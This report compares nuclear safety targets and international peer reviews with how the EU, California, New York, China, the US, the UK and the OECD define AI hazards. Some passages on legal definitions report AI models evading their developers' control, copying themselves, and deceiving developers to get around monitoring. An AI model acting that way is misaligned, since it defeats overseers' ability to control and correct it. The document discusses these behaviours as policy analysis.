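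CDF also applies to fewer reactor designs than dose does. Fuel in a water-cooled reactor has fairly clear failure points, and Proske's definition of core damage includes a fuel rod temperature above 1,200°C. For some other designs, according to MDEP, a core melt may be very difficult to define. This is one reason for the growing interest in Level 3 measures. Gordon and colleagues report that the NRC has recently adopted a licensing approach that uses them for any type of reactor.

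### Uncertainty and missing hazards

Two competent teams can calculate different CDFs for the same plant. The IAEA's *Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (1992) noted that PSA had no recognised standard method, which made it difficult to compare results between studies. In 2018, Wheatley and colleagues still found large differences in method and quality between countries. Analysts, for instance, treat human error and common cause failures differently, and either choice can change the result a great deal.

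The 1992 report alone gave a 90% confidence interval spanning roughly a factor of ten for core damage and up to several powers of ten for releases. If the core damage interval is centred on the invented plant's figure, its CDF could plausibly be anywhere from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁵, so the plant could comfortably meet the Finnish target or miss it by a factor of four.

Regulators must then decide which part of the range to compare with the target. Hirsch, Einfalt and colleagues (1989), in *IAEA Safety Targets and Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a critique commissioned by Greenpeace, complained that the IAEA had not specified this. They favored a cautious value that the true frequency had only a 5% or 1% chance of exceeding. With the 1% version, they wrote, hardly any study then available would have met the agency's targets. Finland has since specified the mean. That is a legitimate choice,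 but a plant that passes still has a real chance of being worse than the target.

Hirsch and colleagues also noted that published figures tend to make the industry look safer than it is. Analysts find faults during a study, the operator repairs them, and the report gives the CDF of the repaired plant. Plants that nobody has studied may still have similar faults. Even after such repairs, the CDF was above 10⁻⁴ in about two-thirds of the American studies that covered both internal failures and external events. This evidence is old and comes from a critic of nuclear power, and operators have improved many plants since, but the point about unstudied plants does not depend on the date.

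A hazard that analysts leave out contributes nothing to the total. In 1992 most PSAs excluded earthquakes and floods from outside the plant. Modern PSAs cover far more, and Holmberg and Knochenhauer observed that widening the scope usually raises the result. If engineers added earthquakes to the invented plant's study and found that they contributed 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, its CDF would rise to 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ without any change to the plant. A regulator enforcing a strict limit would then penalise the operator for a better analysis.

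Analysts also miss sequences they have not imagined. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the significant near misses at American plants between 2000 and 2010. Analysts usually leave out sabotage deliberately. France's limit for new plants excludes malicious acts, and the American safety goals exclude attacks because nobody knows how likely they are. Analysts of AI risk could not leave out misuse in the same way.

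The CDF of a single reactor also doesn't show how likely several reactors on a site are to be damaged together. MDEP's *Position Paper on Safety Goals* (2011) gave typical values for new plants that assumed one reactor per site. Less than six weeks later, a tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, which had six reactors, and three of their cores melted. If a site has six reactors, each with a CDF of 10⁻⁵, and they fail independently, it would have an accident about once in 17,000 years, usually with one damaged core. If the only danger is a wave that would damage all six cores, the site would have an accident once in 100,000 years. The CDF per reactor is the same in both cases, but an emergency planner would prepare for them differently. Britain licenses whole sites and sets some of its targets for the site as well as for each facility. Other countries are still discussing how to do this.

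### Calculated and observed accidents

The world's reactors have now operated long enough to allow a rough check of core damage frequency against the accident record. Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents at commercial plants in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. That is 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one in 3,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. If every reactor had met the newer target of 10⁻⁵, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.15.

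Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, reach a similar rate from a different list of accidents. They count Fukushima once, because the same tsunami caused all three meltdowns, and add a 1967 accident at Chapelcross in Scotland. They exclude military and experimental reactors. This gives four accidents in 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011, or one per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from one per 1,442 to one per 13,548.

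The similarity is partly luck, because the result depends on what counts as core damage. Proske describes the Chapelcross accident as the melting of a fuel element, a much smaller event than the destruction of a core. He also lists core melts at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and, in the Soviet Union, at Leningrad in 1975 and Beloyarsk in 1977, which neither count includes. The table shows how the rate changes depending on which events are counted.

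| Counting rule | Accidents | One accident per |
|---|---|---|
| Wheatley and colleagues, each Fukushima reactor separately | 5 | 3,000 reactor-years |
| The same list with Fukushima counted once | 3 | 5,000 reactor-years |
| Rose and Sweeting, with Chapelcross | 4 | 3,700 reactor-years |
| The same list with Proske's three other melts | 7 | 2,100 reactor-years |

All four rates are higher than the 10⁻⁴ target for existing plants. They are also higher than the best-known early estimate, from a 1975 American study, of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Later American and German studies cited by Rose and Sweeting gave average values from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ for individual designs, so the upper end reached the historical rate.

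Chance could explain some of the gap. If every reactor had a true CDF of 10⁻⁴, the average number of accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be 1.5. The probability of five or more independent accidents would be about 2%, and the probability of three or more would be about 19%. Three is the fairer count because the Fukushima meltdowns were not independent. On that count, the record is worse than the target but does not clearly rule out a true CDF of 10⁻⁴. A true CDF of 10⁻⁵ for the whole historical fleet is much harder to defend, since the probability of three or more accidents would then be about 1 in 2,000.

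But the historical average mixes modern plants with those of the 1960s, and few people claim the old ones met today's targets. To separate them, Wheatley and colleagues used precursors, events that would have damaged the core if something else had also failed. For example, at Fukushima Daini, a few miles from the plant that melted down, one of four outside power lines survived the earthquake and tsunami, and the operators kept control. An analyst estimates the probability that each precursor would have ended in core damage, adds up these probabilities and divides by the reactor-years of operation. Ten precursors with a 1% chance each, over 500 reactor-years, would give a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

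By this method, the CDF of American plants fell by about a factor of 100 after Three Mile Island, to below 10⁻⁴ and perhaps as low as 10⁻⁵ at the best plants. This supports the values operators now calculate, but it is not an independent test, because the probabilities assigned to near misses also come from PSA models. One of the authors also worked at the Leibstadt plant. The team acknowledged that the method may miss very rare disasters beyond what a plant's designers planned for. Such disasters raised the combined estimate for Japan, South Korea and India well above the American one.

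Rose and Sweeting found much slower learning, with the rate of all known incidents and accidents falling from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, a factor of 2.5. The two results are compatible, since plants can have many minor incidents while becoming much better at stopping them from damaging the core. Neither result can establish whether a particular plant's CDF is 10⁻⁵ or 5 × 10⁻⁵.

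### Finding weak points

Many specialists defend CDF on other grounds. In its 1992 report, the IAEA considered conclusions about the relative importance of accident sequences more reliable than statements about absolute risk. Wheatley and colleagues likewise see the main value of PSA in comparing designs and plans. If an analyst sets every failure probability three times too low, the CDF will be badly wrong, but the ranking of the plant's weaknesses will be the same.

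In the invented plant, 77% of the CDF comes from losing outside power. Halving the probability that the backup systems then fail, for example by adding a generator with its own fuel supply, would cut the total from 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁶. Eliminating small pipe breaks would only cut it to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, so an engineer can choose the generator without trusting that the totals are accurate.

This use of PSA has a good record. The 1975 American study may have underestimated the frequency of core melts, but it drew attention to small leaks of cooling water when designers were concentrating on large pipe breaks. Four years later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and let cooling water escape. In Switzerland, a study of the Beznau plant begun in 1983 calculated a high CDF. According to Proske, the operator then strengthened cable trays, electrical cabinets and masonry walls against earthquakes,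 added a backup power supply and improved its emergency procedures.

A mistake that affects all accident sequences equally does not change their ranking, but omitting a hazard can hide the worst weakness. A study of Fukushima that omitted floods would have ranked the dangers there in the wrong order, even if the rest of it was careful.

A strict acceptance value can also bias the analysis. Japanese operators now calculate CDFs between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, so a target of 10⁻⁴ would give them no reason to improve. Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan*, warn that a strict target of 10⁻⁶ could be worse, because analysts might adjust their assumptions, even unconsciously, until the plant passed. This is more likely in Japan because the regulator comments on operators' studies in general terms and does not rigorously verify them. Zheng and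 colleagues propose a fixed upper limit based on harm to health, plus a target for each plant, set below its current CDF and revised every ten years. Operators would have to support the new target with physical improvements to the plant.

This approach puts less weight on the number that countries disagree about and more on the analysis behind it. An American and a Dutch engineer would reach opposite conclusions about the invented plant if they compared its CDF with their national values, but both would recommend work on its emergency power supply.

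## What international nuclear reviewers check

International nuclear reviewers usually look for weaknesses and recommend work, as those two engineers would, without ruling on whether a plant's overall risk is acceptable. They share written standards, most of which concern process. The standards also include dose limits, but CDF targets play almost no part.

The IAEA sends Operational Safety Review Teams (OSARTs) to nuclear plants and organises Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) missions to national regulators. Governments also review one another's reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty.

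| | Plant missions (OSART) | Regulator missions (IRRS) | Convention on Nuclear Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | IAEA staff and up to 16 outside experts | Usually 12 to 21 people, mostly regulators from other countries | The other member governments |
| Length | About two and a half weeks | 9 to 15 days | A two-week meeting, normally every three years |
| Basis for comparison | IAEA standards on running a plant | IAEA requirements for governments and regulators | The articles of the treaty |
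| Return | After 12 to 18 months | After 2 to 4 years | At the next meeting |

### Missions to nuclear plants

An OSART mission begins when the operator sends an invitation through its national regulator or another government body. Under the IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022), the plant's staff then assess their own work against the agency's standards. At least a month before the visit, they send the team information including organisation charts, recent incidents and their causes, radiation dose statistics and the plant's PSAs. The outside reviewers should have at least ten years' experience in the nuclear field, and none may come from the host country.

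On site, the reviewers read documents, interview staff and watch people work. They give priority to observation, because a plant can have excellent written procedures that nobody follows. Suppose a reviewer sees a technician skip a step in a valve test, finds an out-of-date instruction taped beside a control panel, and learns that a supervisor signed off a job without looking at it. Each lapse is minor, but the reviewer groups them under the underlying problem that staff do not reliably follow procedures, and explains how it could affect safety. The reviewer must also cite the paragraph of an IAEA standard that the plant does not meet, and agree on the facts with the plant's staff.

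If the plant falls short of a standard, the team makes a recommendation, which describes the result the plant should achieve but not how to achieve it. The team can make a suggestion if the plant does not clearly fall short but could improve. It can also record a good practice, which is something other plants could copy and is markedly better than what reviewers have seen elsewhere.

Reviewers look at doses in the plant's statistics and check that its radiation protection programme keeps them "below prescribed limits" and as low as reasonably achievable. The guidelines refer reviewers to the Basic Safety Standards for the limits themselves. Few workers come near these shared limits, so they seldom affect the outcome of a review, and reviewers learn more from how the plant plans work in radioactive areas.

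CDF has a weaker role. Reviewers may examine how an operator uses PSA, for example when modifying equipment, but the guidelines set no CDF for plants to meet. The guidelines also forbid reviewers to base a finding on reports by the IAEA's advisory group, so a reviewer could not cite the group's 10⁻⁴ target against a plant with a CDF of 3 × 10⁻⁴. A reviewer could object if the operator had not updated its PSA for years, because an IAEA requirement covers updating.

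Reviewers also see many other numbers, such as a plant's operating limits on pressure and temperature. They check that staff respect these limits. The limits come from each plant's own design and licence, so they differ between plants, but every plant must have them and stay within them.

International reviews of nuclear plants also began without waiting for a risk target. The IAEA set up the OSART programme in 1982 and sent its first team to Kori in South Korea in 1983, but its advisory group did not propose a CDF target until 1988. The early teams did have shared rules, since the agency had published radiation protection standards since 1962 and safety codes for nuclear plants since 1978.

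A smaller team returns after 12 to 18 months and rates each problem as resolved, progressing satisfactorily or progressing insufficiently. A problem counts as resolved only if the plant has dealt with its cause, not just the examples the first team noticed. Replacing the old instruction beside the control panel would not be enough if the plant still had no system for withdrawing old instructions.

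A plant's operator chooses whether to invite an OSART team from the IAEA and can negotiate what the team examines. The government can ask the agency to keep the report restricted. The IAEA describes a mission as neither an inspection nor an audit against national rules. A favourable report therefore does not certify that the plant is safe, though it is useful evidence about how people run it.

### Missions to regulators

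An IRRS team reviews the organisations that write and enforce a country's nuclear safety rules. The regulator first answers a long set of questions based on IAEA standards, analyses its own answers and drafts a plan to correct the weaknesses it found. It sends all this to the team at least two months before the visit. If the material is too poor to review, the IAEA can postpone the mission.

Reviewers mainly compare a country's system with a set of 36 requirements on matters such as the regulator's independence, staff, inspections and power to punish violations. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018), there is "no absolute measure of the adequacy and effectiveness" of national systems. A country with dozens of reactors and one that uses radiation only in hospitals need different regulators. A review team can accept either detailed rules or broad goals,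 as long as the system is compatible with the IAEA's standards.

The team checks numerical limits when it compares national regulations with those standards. Any failure to meet an IAEA requirement should lead to a recommendation. In principle, then, a team could recommend that a government change a rule that allows workers to receive 50 mSv every year. It could not do the same for an unusually lenient CDF target, because the IAEA's requirements contain no CDF value. The wide national differences in CDF values can therefore persist even after repeated reviews.

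Each finding appears in a box with the observation, the IAEA text it is based on and the team's advice. In a recommendation, the team writes that an organisation "should" do something, and in a suggestion, that it "should consider" doing it.

In January 2016, for example, an international team reviewed Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, created after the Fukushima accident. The team found that Japanese law prescribed inspections so rigidly that inspectors had too little freedom to follow up problems or enter a plant whenever they chose. Under the IAEA's requirements, inspectors must have access to any facility at any time and should devote most effort to the greatest risks. The team recommended that the government simplify the inspection system and give inspectors free access.

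Japan's parliament changed the law in 2017, and the regulator began trials of a new inspection system. A follow-up team arrived in January 2020, three months before the system was due to start. Under the guidelines, reviewers can close a finding at this stage if they are confident that the country will finish the work. The reviewers could find the problem and see that the government had acted on it without using a risk target. But they could not yet know whether the new inspections would find more faults, let alone make an accident less likely.

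If the IAEA revises a standard between the two visits, the follow-up team still judges earlier findings against the old version, so that the requirements the country is working to meet do not change. The IAEA warns in its guidelines that the number of findings does not measure one regulator's performance relative to another's, and acknowledges that experts have not agreed on how to measure a regulator's effectiveness.

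### National reports under the Convention

Reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety rely mainly on what governments write about themselves. Britain, for example, must submit a report every three years showing that it complies with the treaty, according to its nuclear regulator (ONR, 2026). The NRC produced the American report, *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), jointly with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body.

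According to the IAEA's *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, governments submit their reports seven and a half months before the meeting. Other governments send written questions and comments no later than four months before, and answers are due a month before. At the meeting, delegates in groups of countries discuss each report and agree on a short review of each country. They can identify challenges, make suggestions and commend good practices.

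The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Sweden* (2026), for example, lists Sweden's 13 power reactors, six of them operating, and discusses the country's challenges. The review group, which included Sweden, reached its conclusions by consensus. This gives a government good reason to accept the result, but it also makes harsh criticism unlikely.

The full membership must agree too. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) covers the most recent meeting, held in Vienna from 13 to 24 April 2026. Delegates approved the summary by consensus, according to the French regulator ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety*. France, Japan and Canada also proposed talks on which types of reactor the 30-year-old treaty covers, since designs are changing quickly.

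The treaty obliges governments to have an independent regulator, assess the safety of their plants, prepare for emergencies and choose sites carefully. The only dose limits it mentions are "national" ones, and it sets no figure for CDF. The nuclear policy analyst Mark Hibbs explains in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (2015) that members are legally bound to maintain a high level of safety but not to meet specific technical benchmarks. No one can force a member to carry out its general duties either.

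The Convention's defenders see an advantage in this. It had 98 parties by December 2025, and even governments that dislike outside control write reports and answer questions. If many parties raise the same concern about one country, that country's regulator can cite it in arguments at home.

The IAEA maintains that the process has improved nuclear safety. Its main reasons are that governments assess themselves, read each other's reports and share good practices. These are plausible ways to improve safety, but they don't measure it. Hibbs thinks the Convention may well have raised standards, but that nobody can really quantify its success.

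### The attempt to toughen the Convention

Because of the Fukushima accident, some governments concluded that general duties were not enough. Soon after the accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making IAEA standards and peer reviews compulsory. China, India and the United States, among others, rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a narrower change, an amendment to Article 18, which covers the design and construction of plants. The amendment would require designers to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that caused long-term contamination of land outside the plant. Existing plants would have to pursue the same objective through safety improvements.

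Few governments objected to the requirement for new plants, but they disagreed about old ones. The dispute especially concerned the United States, where officials feared that owners would have to close plants they could not afford to rebuild. Most European governments supported the amendment. Their regulators had long required owners to keep upgrading old plants, while American regulators had relied more on cheaper measures that they considered effective. Hibbs adds that reactor manufacturers lobbied their governments, since a rule could favour one design over another. For instance, some reactors have a structure under the vessel to catch molten fuel, while others keep the fuel inside the vessel.

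Opponents had effectively defeated the amendment before governments met in Vienna in February 2015. The conference unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The declaration keeps the Swiss objective for new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and "reasonably practicable" improvements. France's regulator regarded the declaration as a setback because it is not legally binding.

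The Swiss text gave no figures for the area of land, the level of contamination or the probability. According to Hibbs, members would have had to decide after adoption what the amendment required. They disagreed over a binding description of the harm to avoid, before anyone had proposed a way to measure it or an acceptance value. The episode therefore does not prove that governments will reject a common number.

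The fear of losing members was also reasonable. If a strict rule had driven out countries with older reactors, reviewers would have lost contact with some of the plants that most needed attention. Keeping those countries in meant letting each one decide what was practicable.

### Europe's stress tests

European governments had meanwhile run a much more demanding review. Within weeks of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, they called for "stress tests" of nuclear plants. The European Commission and a group of national regulators agreed on a specification in May. Fifteen European Union countries, Switzerland and Ukraine took part.

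The specification required operators to consider increasingly severe earthquakes and floods and find the point at which the plant could no longer cool its fuel. They also had to assume that the plant lost its outside electricity, then its backup generators, and then its normal supply of cooling water, however unlikely this was. For each case, they reported how long the staff would have before the fuel was damaged and what the staff could do in that time.

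This gave reviewers two of the three parts of a common measure: they agreed on the harm and largely on the procedure, but had no acceptance value. Suppose one plant could survive a flood one metre higher than its designers had planned for, and another could survive a flood three metres higher. Reviewers could see which plant had more room for error, but the specification did not determine whether one metre was enough.

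Operators finished their reports in October 2011, and national regulators reviewed them by the end of the year. Teams from other countries then examined the national reports and visited each country, finishing in April 2012. In October 2012 the Commission reported that almost every plant needed improvements, which it expected to cost €10 billion to €25 billion in total. At four reactors, staff would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all electrical power or the normal means of removing heat.

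Reviewers can find serious weaknesses and set priorities without first agreeing on a passing score. The short time available at those four reactors, for example, was alarming by any reasonable standard. The tests also produced comparable results in about a year, far faster than governments have ever agreed on a core damage frequency (CDF).

How much credit the peer reviewers deserve is less clear. The operators did most of the analysis, and national regulators had the legal power to order repairs. The tests took place just after a disaster, when refusing to cooperate would have been politically difficult. They also left out terrorism, which governments handled separately. The foreign teams spent only a few days in each country and could not check every calculation.

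The reviewers did use some acceptance values. Their final advice included designing for natural hazards so severe that they should occur no more than once in 10,000 years. This value concerned the severity of the flood or earthquake, not the total risk from the plant. Regulators could agree on it more easily than on a core damage frequency (CDF) because they did not have to accept one another's models of everything that could fail afterwards. After the reviewers gave this advice, the Commission reported that 54 of the 145 reactors did not meet current standards for calculating earthquake risk, and 62 did not meet those for floods.

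The specification also drew on decades of shared engineering knowledge. European regulators already agreed that the plants had to keep their fuel cool, and they knew roughly how long water takes to boil away. The exercise is therefore good evidence that a review can work before anyone sets an acceptance value, but much weaker evidence that it can work when experts disagree about the harm or how to test for it.

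### The 2007 review of Japan

In June 2007 an IRRS team spent about a week reviewing Japan's regulatory system. The main regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which belonged to the same ministry as the agency promoting nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission also wrote safety guides.

The team found a comprehensive legal framework and recommended that Japan clarify the roles of NISA and the commission. It judged NISA effectively independent of the promotional agency and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. It also advised NISA to keep developing its approach to accidents worse than those the plants were designed for.

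Less than three weeks after the visit, an earthquake shook the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant more strongly than its designers had allowed for, but the plant shut down safely. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), also owned Fukushima Daiichi. In 2008 engineers working for TEPCO calculated that a tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi could reach 15.7 metres, far above the roughly 6 metres for which the company had prepared. TEPCO did not build new defences, and it gave NISA the figure only on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded Fukushima Daiichi.

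Japan's national report under the Convention had contained no warning either. In 2010 the government stated that "Japan has ensured implementation of the CNS". Hibbs concludes that, in retrospect, Japan had not met the Convention's standards on regulatory independence or safe siting. A parliamentary investigation in 2012 found that the industry had captured its regulators, and the government replaced NISA with an authority outside the ministry.

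The 2007 team applied a standard on independence but mistakenly accepted an arrangement that looked adequate in documents and interviews and did not work when a regulator needed to confront a powerful company. This is a serious problem for process standards, because a week of conversations may not reveal whether officials would order an expensive repair against a company's wishes.

The team did correctly identify two weaknesses: the unclear division of roles and the incomplete approach to severe accidents. Japan was free to act slowly on both, and it hosted no follow-up mission before the accident. Even a better review would not have been enough unless someone could insist that Japan fix the problems it found.

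One case cannot show how often such reviews fail, especially since there is no accident to investigate when a review prevents one. A CDF target might not have saved the plant, since the analysis could have left out tsunamis. An IRRS mission reviews the regulator, so recalculating the flood risk at Fukushima was not the team's job.

A narrower numerical requirement, such as that every plant withstand a once-in-10,000-year flood, might have helped more. TEPCO would have had to estimate the size of that flood and show NISA the result. The estimate would have been uncertain, and TEPCO could have argued for a low one, but a visiting reviewer could have asked to see it.

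## Which harms count as AI hazards

Nuclear reviewers disagree about acceptance values but agree that the harm to prevent is radiation reaching people or land. Governments have no such agreement about AI. Their laws and agencies use terms such as "systemic risk", "catastrophic risk" and "AI hazard", and one term can cover an event that another does not.

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Over a year, criminals in several countries use one of the most capable AI models to run investment frauds. The model writes the messages, imitates relatives' voices on the phone and keeps conversations going for weeks. The criminals choose the victims, monitor the calls and collect the money. Four million people lose an average of $500, or $2 billion in total, and nobody is physically hurt.

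### Systemic risk in the European Union

The European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces the definition of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the companies that build on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

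The Act defines risk in general as a combination of probability and severity, much as safety engineers do, but its definition of systemic risk sets no minimum for either. The definition includes no threshold for deaths or financial loss. Harm doesn't have to be likely, since "reasonably foreseeable" effects count as well as actual ones.

*Recital 110*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, gives examples. They include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security (artificialintelligenceact.eu). They also include models that copy themselves, discrimination, disinformation, and a single event that sets off a chain reaction across a city (European Commission).

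The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is more selective. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They must also look for other risks, including threats to fundamental rights.

The fraud wave probably qualifies as a systemic risk. It threatens economic security, and deceiving millions of people fits the code's description of harmful manipulation. The developer could object that the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This objection is a good one if criminals could have stolen as much with a two-year-old model. Read literally, the definition of systemic risk can therefore stop covering a danger as it becomes common.

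The Act has a separate term, "serious incident", for events that have already happened. A single death qualifies, as does serious harm to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition leaves open whether to add up losses of $500, which are mostly minor individually but very serious in total.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier developers, in September 2025. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a "single incident" in which a model does one of the following:

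- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Fraud can count, because the law includes "theft by false pretense". The hypothetical fraud wave falls outside the definition because criminals supervised the model. If they had told an AI agent to make money and let it run unsupervised for a year, the conduct would qualify. Lawyers would then have to decide whether four million thefts by one agent were a single incident, a term the law does not define. If an agent stole $1.1 billion from one bank in an afternoon, that would clearly be a single incident.

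The figures of 50 people and $1 billion in SB 53 define only how large a harm must be, so they are not acceptance values. Finland similarly uses 100 terabecquerels of caesium to define a large release, but it also specifies how often such a release may happen. SB 53 gives no such frequency, so a developer must judge whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 51 deaths is "material".

The law's opening findings do not explain the figures, whereas the NRC derived its safety goals from the risks people already faced. An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed in 2025, set the threshold at more than 100 people and the same $1 billion. Dividing the money by the people implies a value of $10 million per person killed or seriously injured in the draft and $20 million in the final law. Legislators may not have thought of it this way, but the change doubled the weight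 of people relative to property. Like any sharp cut-off, the threshold also produces odd results, since an incident that seriously injures 51 people counts but one that kills 50 does not.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the catastrophic risks addressed by California's SB 53 with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. The law also covers some smaller events as "critical safety incidents". A single injury qualifies if it results from loss of control of a model or from theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also qualifies, even if no one is injured, provided that the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

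New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. Its sponsors originally used the term "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as an event that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment replaced that term and required the harm to come from a single incident. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also excludes losses in share value. If the fraud wave made a bank's share price collapse, that loss would not count towards the $1 billion.

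Two legislatures reached a common definition of harm in under a year, mainly because one copied the other. They are in the same country and regulate largely the same companies, so agreeing was much easier than it would be for the United States and China.

### China's safety governance framework

A Chinese national standards committee published its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a second version in September 2025. The framework is guidance and creates no legal duties by itself. The 2025 version divides risks into weaknesses in the technology, dangers from its use, and wider effects on society.

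The framework's list is the broadest of those compared here. It includes cyberattacks, help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, AI escaping human control, discrimination, crime (including the fraud wave), job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots. It also covers the use of AI to spread false information or interfere in a country's politics. The framework sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss for a harm to count, and a risk can be listed without an estimate of its probability.

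Political content is more prominent in China's binding rules. Regulations from 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". They also forbid content that incites people to overthrow the political system. A European regulator might consider the same restriction a violation of fundamental rights, which the AI Act lists among the harms to prevent.

### What the American and British testing bodies look for

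Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government wanted it to study serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also researches loss of control over AI and how persuasive chatbots are.

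The US Commerce Department made a similar change in June 2025, when it turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden flaws and malign foreign influence in other countries' systems. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that measured, among other things, how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

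Neither remit contains a number, but "demonstrable" is stricter than the EU's "reasonably foreseeable". An official could use it to set aside loss of control until someone showed it was a practical danger. The fraud wave is plainly within the British institute's remit and probably outside CAISI's, unless officials treated it as a cybersecurity problem.

American priorities may also become harder for outsiders to see. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified process for choosing which models the government will ask to examine before release, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Brookings found it unclear how this process would relate to CAISI's own tests.

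### Hazards and incidents at the OECD

In 2024 the OECD published definitions that governments could use to record what goes wrong with AI. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

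The OECD uses "hazard" slightly differently from safety engineers. An engineer calls a tank of chlorine a hazard because of what it contains, while an analyst using the OECD's term would more naturally record an event, such as a guard finding the tank's valve open and closing it in time.

The fraud wave is an incident because people lost money. A single $500 theft would be one too, since the definition has no minimum. Because the definition includes a "series of events", an analyst can also treat all four million cases as one incident, which is difficult under California's wording. If the developer's tests had shown beforehand that the model could run such frauds, that test result might have counted as a hazard.

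| Definition or remit | Loss of control | Manipulation | Discrimination | Political content | The fraud wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Harm to democratic processes | Probably covered |
| California and New York | Yes | Only as unsupervised extortion or theft | No | No | Not covered |
| China's framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covered |
| CAISI | Not named | Foreign influence | No | Tested in Chinese models | Probably not covered |
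| UK institute | Yes | Yes, in research | Not a focus | Not a focus | Covered |
| OECD | If it could cause a listed harm | If it could cause a listed harm | As a rights violation | As a rights violation | An incident |

People applying these definitions would reach different verdicts on the fraud wave even if they agreed on all the facts, because the definitions differ on whether to add small losses together, whether human supervision matters, and which kinds of harm count.

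### Evidence, values and political interest

Some disagreements between governments would shrink if they had better evidence. The best guide to what experts dispute is the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it. The 2026 edition treats as established that criminals use AI for scams and blackmail, and that both criminals and state-linked groups use it in cyberattacks. Its contributors were unsure whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, and how much it would help a novice make a biological weapon. Opinions varied greatly on how likely it is that people will lose control of AI, and economists disagreed about how many jobs AI would affect.

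By this account, fraud is among the best-documented harms from AI, although the report found little systematic data on how common or costly it is. The laws in California and New York still exclude most fraud. A lack of evidence is not the reason, because legislators could accept all the evidence on fraud and still want a law limited to catastrophes.

At a Brookings meeting in July 2026, participants saw growing agreement on AI risks across international forums, partly because of this report and a similar one from a United Nations scientific panel. Both reports cover biological risks, cyberattacks, labour markets and people's autonomy, and both identify gaps in how developers measure risks before release. Participants noted that the safety report's main categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) also appear in Chinese AI law. They disagreed about whether Chinese officials already take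 catastrophic risk seriously or would do so only after seeing much more capable AI.

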